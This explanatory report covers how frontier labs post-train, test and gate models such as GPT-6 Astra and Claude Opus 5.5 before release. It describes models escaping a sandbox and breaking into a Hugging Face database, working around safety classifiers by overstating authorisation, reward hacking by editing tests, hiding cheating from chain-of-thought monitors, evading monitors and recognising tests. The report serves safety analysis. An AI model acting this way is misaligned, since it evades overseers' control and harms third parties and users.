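# Who trains and tests AI models before release, and how the leadership of those teams affects release decisions

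## What happens to a model between training and release?

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, usually a large language model that can write, program and operate a computer for a person. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build them. Before a company releases a frontier model, some of its teams turn the raw trained model into a usable product, some test whether it is dangerous or misbehaves, and some build protections around it. Their results go to the people who decide whether to release the model, when, and to whom.

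The stages are easiest to follow in a single case, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 after several weeks of delay and publicly described many of the tests that caused the delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives comparable detail in its system cards, the reports labs publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

### From base model to release candidate

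Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. The resulting base model can continue a passage convincingly, but it is not yet an assistant and may answer a question with a list of further questions. Developers do some safety work at this stage, mostly by filtering harmful material out of the data. OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

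Post-training is all the later training that makes a base model follow instructions, reason, use tools and behave as its developers intend. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as a cycle. The model writes new answers, a second model scores them, and developers use the scores to train the first model further. They repeat this several times to produce the final model. In figures Lambert reproduces from the research firm SemiAnalysis, pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If the direction is right, most training compute now goes to the stage where developers are still settling how the model behaves.

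During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). The release candidate is the checkpoint that a lab proposes to release. Labs also keep side versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Testers need such a version because a refusal to answer a dangerous question reveals little about whether the model could have answered it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, so that the result does not understate it.

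### Tests on many checkpoints

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause severe harm. An alignment evaluation measures whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could gain by behaving otherwise. Astra went through both, and the results supported different conclusions.

OpenAI compares the results of capability evaluations with capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a lab says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" threshold. For a model at the "Critical" threshold, it also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

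OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Testers first ran a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. They worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. The company had suspected for weeks that Astra might cross the Critical threshold, and it concluded from these results that Astra had.

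Astra appeared better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber test and added "honeypots", which were opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, took these opportunities in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI was measuring its own models under artificial conditions, and the results don't show how either model would respond to unfamiliar kinds of temptation.

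Developers repeat both sorts of evaluation as a model develops. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail) access to successive snapshots over several months. Anthropic works in a similar way. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's account of a check on its dangerous-capability tests, which used two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version.

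Early testing gives developers time to act on what they learn, but the checkpoint they test may differ from the model that the public receives. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays Financial Times reporting from April 2025, cites a former technical employee who called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true in a given case, but an outsider can't check it without access to both versions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 avoids most of the problem by reporting results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

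Post-training, evaluation and safeguard work form a loop that a model may go through many times before anyone proposes releasing it. According to OpenAI, red-team findings often lead to retraining, refined instructions or new safeguards in the product, and evaluation results also inform decisions about whether a model may go forward. Testers have to test the model again after each change, because training that repairs one behaviour can disturb another.

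### Safeguards and use inside the company

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Some are trained into the model, such as refusals. Others operate outside it and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring that can halt a task, and limits on who gets access. Safeguards need their own tests because one that works against ordinary users may fail against a determined attacker. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, which is a reason to keep the safeguards outside the model.

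OpenAI announced in April 2025 that a Capabilities Report would assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report would describe the design of the protections and check whether they work.

A lab's staff usually start using a model before the public does. Practical use by employees is called internal deployment, while making the model available to people or organisations outside the lab is external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. A checkpoint like this, where a model cannot advance until named people have reviewed stated evidence, is called a release gate. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system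 is safe enough for a stated use.

The early gates exist because an unreleased model can already do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including an unreleased one, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing such incidents to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Astra played no part in the attack, but OpenAI still paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also lists a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff may use it.

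A model can also be dangerous before internal deployment. On 20 September a research model still in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages and code, so the lab has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

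Internal use can also reveal behaviour that laboratory tests may miss. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The company included the cases in its alignment assessment before release.

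### Who does the work

The stages above involve three functions: shaping, which changes the model's behaviour through training; testing, which produces evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves; and safeguard work, which limits the harm that remains. These functions do not correspond one-to-one with teams. People who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, are both shaping it and building a safeguard.

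Organisation charts also change quickly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness, its term for work on severe risks, to run capability evaluations and model how harm could occur. The role was in the Safety Systems organisation. Eight months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which the company denied to the news site TNW. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it is undisputed that separate senior people are now responsible for the biological and cyber work.

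For OpenAI and Anthropic, the division of work looked like this at the dates given:

| Lab | Function | Who carries it out | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shaping | Model developers, who also review test results | April 2025, OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Testing | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under Saachi Jain, head of safety | August 2026, TNW |
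| OpenAI | Safeguards | Platform safety teams, which set usage policies, monitor use and enforce the rules | February 2025, OpenAI (2025) |
| Anthropic | Shaping | Anthropic, with workers from outside data platforms who choose between model answers | September 2026, Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Testing | Mostly Anthropic itself, with outside evaluators for part of the work | September 2026, Anthropic |
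| Anthropic | Safeguards | Anthropic, with verification programmes that vet users for wider access | September 2026, Anthropic |

Outside evaluators test models before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two that evaluated the September 2026 model, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic considers the evaluators' findings in its launch decisions but makes those decisions itself.

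### The range of release decisions

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards. Company leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees leadership's decision and can delay a release. The decision is rarely just whether to release the model.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to respect restrictions more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop a task in progress. It also limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days.

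Anthropic has made one trained model into two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to general users and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted individuals and organisations. A lab can also send risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks that users give Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic's classifiers also block some harmless requests from legitimate users. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company accepts a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works to reduce these mistaken blocks.

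A lab can withhold a model altogether, at least for a time. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would misuse, and in 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also raises the possibility of keeping a model internal if its risks outweigh its benefits, and releasing only the tools or technologies it develops. After a model is released, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for further risk assessment, and the platform safety teams pass what they learn from public use back to the teams working on earlier stages.

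Choosing among these options takes judgement because test results often don't settle the matter. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage, but decided that the increase did not affect its deployment assessment. OpenAI released Astra although its tests showed that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Other people looking at the same results might have asked for more training or a narrower release, so the outcome may depend partly on who leads these teams.

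## What does a post-training team do?

A post-training team turns a base model into an assistant or agent that the company could release. Lambert groups the team's methods into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For each method, someone must decide what counts as good behaviour, and the team's leader makes many of those decisions.

### The training methods

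Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a large set of prompts. The model being trained then predicts each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it gives the correct token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. After enough examples, the model answers questions reliably, but it has only learned to imitate. The examples don't show which of two fluent answers people would prefer or correct the mistakes the model makes when it writes on its own.

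Preference training uses answers that the model writes itself:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

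In the usual version, the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until this formula gives the highest probability to the choices people made. In 2022, OpenAI combined supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning in InstructGPT, and Lambert treats this combination as the standard early recipe. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs of answers.

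A reward model only approximates people's judgement, which has faults of its own. If raters tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, the reward model will score agreement highly. With enough training, the main model may also find strange answers that score well although no rater would have liked them. Developers therefore often penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. The objective is to maximise

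average reward − β × D(model ‖ reference)

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the reference's. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the current model, divide the probability the current model gave each answer by the probability the reference gave it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. D is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the current model gives more answers that the reference would rarely give.

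Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily training penalizes the model for departing from the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour but limits how much reward it gains, including reward that comes from the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose, to illustrate the effect of β, that the reference model answers a certain question frankly 80% of the time and flatteringly 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering answer 2. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The flattering answer's share rises from 20% to 29% with β at 2, to 65% with β at 0.5, and to 97% with β at 0.2. A very large β would keep the share close to 20% but not push it lower, because the penalty only preserves what the reference model already did,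 so a team that wants less flattery than that has to change the reward or the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a test that a program can run. Developers give the model a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and let it make several attempts. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. In a common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the team needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. The Chinese lab DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement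 learning central to its R1 model, released in January 2025.

A program can check that code passes its tests, but passing doesn't prove the model solved the problem. A model that edits the tests, or writes code that recognises the test inputs, earns the same reward as a model that fixes the bug. Developers call this reward hacking. Many tasks also have no automatic check, such as writing tactful feedback on an essay. Lambert says labs rely heavily on language models to grade these tasks, and a grader can have the same kinds of weakness as a reward model.

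### The work at scale: Tülu 3

These methods take a lot of trial and error. Lambert worked on Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the research institute Ai2, and gives figures for it in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The team had more than 20 members and started from Meta's three Llama 3.1 base models. It worked from mid-July 2024 until the release on 21 November and kept 100 to 600 graphics processors (GPUs) in use throughout.

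The team ran most of its experiments on the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The running times below are for supervised fine-tuning on about a million prompts.

| Model size | Share of experiments | GPUs for one run | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | About 80% or more | Usually 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
| 70 billion parameters | About 19% | Usually 32 or 64 | 2 to 3 days |
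| 405 billion parameters | A handful of runs | 256 | Several days |

Lambert's rule is to experiment on the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. Testing an idea that fails then takes a day on a few machines instead of most of a week on hundreds. He found that results from the small model carried over well to larger ones, although these tended to need less data and gentler adjustments.

Over the project, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but most came from the hundreds of experimental training runs. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The team trained many models in the last few weeks. Lambert estimates that curating data probably took more hours than anything else. He says a team usually has to retrain many times even after it reaches its original targets.

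Tülu 3 shows the kind of work involved, but a frontier lab's problem is harder. The Tülu team tried to improve results on about 10 evaluations, while frontier labs track hundreds. A change that improves one result can worsen several others, and somebody has to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. Lambert wrote that good practice for managing so many targets was far from established.

### Frontier teams in 2026

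Recipes have since changed. Lambert says some developers now train many specialist models, each for a different kind of task, and then combine their abilities in one final model. The final model writes its own answers and learns from the relevant specialist's feedback on them. Xiaomi introduced the method with its MiMo-V2-Flash model, and Lambert says DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models use it too. Separate groups can build the specialists without much contact, but the lab still has to decide how much each specialist should influence the model it releases.

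Training tasks have also become much longer. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts made in one day of a training run. The median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 2 minutes and one turn for a simple instruction. Long attempts make each experiment slower and more expensive. Labs have much more computing power than Ai2 had, but a leader may still have fewer full-scale trials to choose from than the team would like.

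OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, which was online in June 2026, describes a team that prepares models for ChatGPT and for the interface that outside developers use, and that conducts research "as a final step to prepare for real world deployment". By October the same description appeared in OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, which called the team "Personal AGI". In both versions the team is responsible for making models "safe, efficient, and reliable", and the new employee would improve the models and build evaluations that track the improvement. A job advertisement is weak evidence of who has authority. "Final step" describes the team's place in research, and safety reviews still apply before a model reaches the public.

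A second OpenAI team trains agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. According to OpenAI's September 2026 job advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, the team builds the training data, the simulated environments in which agents practise, and the graders. Staff turn judgements about behaviour, such as that an agent should disagree honestly with its user, into evaluations, examples and reward signals. They then carry the change through a major training run and into the product. OpenAI wants applicants who can explain why one response feels thoughtful and another does not.

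OpenAI used to keep some of this work in a separate group, the Model Behavior team, whose roughly 14 researchers shaped how the company's models interact with people. In August 2025 the chief research officer told staff in a memo that the group would join the larger post-training team and report to its leader, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change. The move put the people who define good behaviour in the same team as the people who can train it into a model, which probably makes their work quicker. It also meant that one leader could settle disagreements between the two groups without involving more senior managers, for example over a change that made a model more capable but less pleasant or less honest. TechCrunch did not report any such disagreement, so the reorganization's effect on particular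 models is unknown.

### What the leader decides

Labs keep the structure of their training teams secret, and they surely divide authority differently. But the work described above requires a post-training leader to decide repeatedly what to reward, which groups' changes go into the main run, which checkpoint goes forward, and when to stop.

The choice of reward has the widest effect because the model may pursue that reward in situations that nobody tested. In the advertisement for agent training, OpenAI asks staff to study which behaviours produce trust, satisfaction, continued use and successful outcomes. These goals can conflict. An agent that praises a bad business plan may satisfy the user more and bring them back more often, but the plan is still bad. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A leader who gives continued use more weight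 than successful outcomes is making a decision about safety, even if the team considers it a product decision.

Deciding which changes to include is difficult because many groups produce improvements for a single model. Lambert describes this in Interconnects as a bottleneck. A lab can easily add people who collect data or write evaluations, but it can't easily expand the small group that combines everyone's work. He advises labs to keep that group small and to separate teams only where they don't need to design things jointly. For example, one team might work on training algorithms while another works on the model's character.

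Lambert's strongest warning is about senior directors who block a release until it includes results from their own groups. If that happens, he writes, "the entire system will crumble". For example, a director responsible for a coding product might hold back a model until it includes that group's new training data, even if the training team has found that the data makes the model worse at following instructions. The team must then include the data or miss the release date, and its experiments no longer determine what goes into the model. Lambert lists related failures, such as insisting that every team member contribute something to the final product, or letting groups force their way into an important project. Leaders can also impose a technical choice that the experiments don't support. He concedes that such orders sometimes succeed, because so many techniques work, but thinks they set a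 bad precedent.

Lambert's warning is plausible but thinly supported. He draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs and names no company where directors have behaved this way. From how quickly Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini group release good models, he infers that they let information flow upwards from the people who train the models. Their speed could owe as much to money and computing power. He is also writing about how to produce strong models on time. His warning as worded would cover a safety director who holds back a release until the model passes a test, but that director wants to know whether the model is dangerous, while the director in Lambert's example wants the group's work in the model.

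### Choosing between checkpoints

Near the end of a project, a team may have several good checkpoints with different strengths. In a hypothetical example, testers compare two candidates with the model the company currently offers and count how often each candidate flatters users in a set of test cases.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in user comparisons | 56% | 53% |
| Flattery in test cases | 12% | 5% |
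| Score: 0.9 × wins − 0.1 × flattery | 49.2 | 47.2 |
| Flattery no higher than 8%? | No | Yes |

A leader who ranks candidates by the score picks A, which gets 49.2 (0.9 × 56 − 0.1 × 12) to B's 47.2 (0.9 × 53 − 0.1 × 5). A leader who sets a limit of 8% on flattery rejects A and picks B. Both leaders have the same test results and take flattery into account, but only the first lets enough popularity make up for flattery above 8%.

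The leader also has to choose the weights in the score. If the two weights add up to 1, A scores higher when the weight on wins is above 0.7, and B scores higher when it is below. The leader can't tell from the test results whether 0.9 or 0.6 is right. The score may also reward A for flattery, because if users like flattery, some of A's extra wins come from it, and the score counts those wins at full weight before subtracting a small penalty.

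Chance could also explain some of the differences between A and B. Suppose each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons and each flattery rate from 200 test cases. The three-point gap in wins is then only about 1.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a random error), so A and B could easily be equally popular. The seven-point gap in flattery is about 2.5 times its standard error and is much less likely to be due to chance. Yet the score gives the win rate nine times as much weight as the flattery rate. A team that picks the best of several hundred checkpoints also tends to pick one whose results were partly luck, so it should run fresh tests on the winner before anyone relies on those results.

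A fixed limit treats 7.9% and 8.1% as entirely different, although testers could hardly tell them apart. It also protects users only if somebody sets it before the results arrive. A leader who wants to release A after seeing that it flatters in 12% of cases can find reasons for a limit of 15%.

### When to stop

Teams ordinarily end a project when each further week brings less improvement, as when the Tülu team's scores levelled off. Frontier labs now also have reasons to stop a run that is still making a model more capable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, so a run without warnings isn't necessarily safe.

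A company that gives up on a candidate model can keep the pre-trained base model and repeat only the later training. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Being able to reuse the base model makes it easier for a post-training leader to give up on a bad candidate, although the team still loses time and misses its release date.

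OpenAI has proposed taking part of this decision away from the people who run the training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but admits that this is harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

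*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review should work. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. The senior leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this responsibility to count in performance reviews.

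Under these rules a post-training leader could still stop a run alone but not continue one. At the time of the report OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice. They will restrain a leader only if the reviewers use the veto when a delay would be expensive.

### How training affects the later safety review

Some post-training choices determine how much safety reviewers can find out. The clearest case concerns the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which developers call its chain of thought. Suppose a model is fixing a program and writes that it can't solve the problem, so it will alter the tests to make them pass. A monitor that reads this can catch the cheating even if the finished code looks normal. OpenAI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The company evaluates this during training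 and before deployment.

If the automatic grader also reads the reasoning and gives a low reward whenever the model writes that it will cheat, the model can earn a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader doesn't detect the cheating itself, both get the same reward, and training may well produce hidden cheating. Reviewers would then find fewer suspicious passages and the model would look better behaved, but they would have lost the evidence they need to check whether it is.

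OpenAI therefore recommends that automatic graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. But a grader that can't read the reasoning will miss some cheating it could have caught, and the model will then earn reward for it. OpenAI also recommends that agents and human reviewers look for faulty tasks in the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. These measures may reduce the amount of cheating that is rewarded.

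Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. If the team keeps changing the training until monitors stop flagging suspicious reasoning, it is selecting for models that don't trigger the monitors. Some of those models will have stopped misbehaving, but others may still misbehave without writing about it. The risk is smaller than when graders reward the reasoning directly, because people intervene far less often than graders do, but it grows with the number of attempts. A safety reviewer would therefore want to know how many times the team changed the training in response to flags, as well as how many flags remain.

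Training can also weaken later tests. A model that has practised in thousands of artificial environments may learn to recognise them, and may then behave differently in a safety test than in real use. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track test recognition during training and set levels that would block further progress. The post-training team has the best chance to act on such a finding because it can still replace the environments and train again. Evaluators who receive the finished checkpoint can only measure how often the model recognises a test and trust its good results less.

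## What do the evaluation teams test, and how far can the results be trusted?

Evaluation teams use different methods to test a model's capabilities, its alignment and its safeguards. The results alone don't determine whether a model is released, because someone has to judge how much a score matters and how much the testers could have missed.

### Capability tests

In biology, testers often measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview used a typical mix of methods. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card, reports that at least 12 experts tried the model and gave its uplift a median score of 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. In a separate trial of help with virology protocols, the average number of critical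 failures was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so differences between participants may affect the average as much as differences between models.

Anthropic compares this evidence with thresholds that it defines in words rather than by a number of critical failures. "CB-1" capabilities relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" capabilities to making novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same online summary, Mythos Preview stayed below CB-2 because it over-complicated its plans and couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Reaching that conclusion required judging that these weaknesses mattered more than the time the model saved.

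Tests also go out of date as models improve. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's later CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and run more trials with human participants.

OpenAI reports its conclusions as levels. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. Readers can't tell from a level how close a model came to the next one or how confident the evaluators were.

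### Why weak elicitation gives false reassurance

A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, had poor tools, run out of time or misunderstood the instructions. Evaluators try to rule out these other explanations before they treat a failure as evidence of safety. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for the test.

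Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the attempts are independent. The 64% is the better measure of the danger when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't.

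Most elicitation mistakes lower a model's score. A tester who gives the model poor tools will usually underestimate it, and the low score looks the same as a less capable model's. thezvi found an example in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, where one test had not brought out the model's full ability. Evaluators who are short of time are therefore more likely to report that a model is safe, even if they are honest.

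Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, using a helpful-only version of the model so that refusals would not lower the score. This version performed better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

Labs also have to decide which product settings need their own tests. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel when it answers. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could change the risk. This saves work, but evaluators must guess where the extra computing matters before testing it.

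### Alignment tests

Alignment evaluators put a model in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. Anthropic's largest test of this kind is an automated behavioural audit. For Opus 5.5, the audit used roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). For Opus 4.8, Anthropic supplemented its simulations with monitoring, reports from pilot users and a review of the training data.

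The results are mostly either rates, such as the share of scenarios in which a model takes an unauthorised action, or comparisons with earlier models. Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in the audit. Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely to go beyond the limits users set or to take actions that are hard to reverse.

Evaluators still have to decide how serious each remaining fault is. thezvi reports in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that Anthropic noted Opus 5.5 sometimes accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify and abandons its own doubts or plans. thezvi connects this with a general tendency to defer to people. A deferential model may score well for staying within its instructions, but someone pretending to be in charge may also mislead it more easily. If evaluators average the two effects, a release committee can't tell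 which one will matter more in practice.

AI models do some of the grading in these tests, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. A grader similar to the model under test may miss the same things, so evaluators need to check samples by hand and measure how often the grader is wrong.

### Safeguard tests

People who test safeguards act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 with outside red teams, with attackers that adapt to the defences, and with a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, and ran automated attacks to look for new ones.

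A safeguard test shows how often attacks succeed, what the worst weakness found was, and how often harmless requests are mistakenly refused. It takes judgement to decide how bad a weakness is and how many harmless requests the company will block to prevent it. How far the results can be trusted also depends on how long and how skilfully the testers searched. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is more reassuring if experienced attackers spent weeks looking for one than if the search took an afternoon.

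Test results depend on which safeguards are switched on. In coding and computer-use tests without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found the cyber safeguards around the model about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but they have more malicious requests to stop because the model itself refuses fewer.

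### How Anthropic reached its conclusions on Opus 5.5

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 contains several findings about severe risk. They rest on rather different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Results that carried it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, but not CB-2 | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and several of the same disqualifying weaknesses | The earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 |
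| Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers | No sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and consistent results from outside testers | Anthropic's measures of its own speed |
| "Low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | The wider argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Tests, monitoring and assumptions about hidden misbehaviour |

In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, then did the same for Opus 5.5, largely because it resembled Mythos 5.1.

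Comparing a new model with its predecessor is quick and often sensible, but it won't reveal when small improvements across several models have added up to a large one. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. If those weaknesses do prevent a model from replacing a scarce expert, better scores elsewhere don't change the finding. The company gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, so a mistake about CB-2 would not leave the model unprotected.

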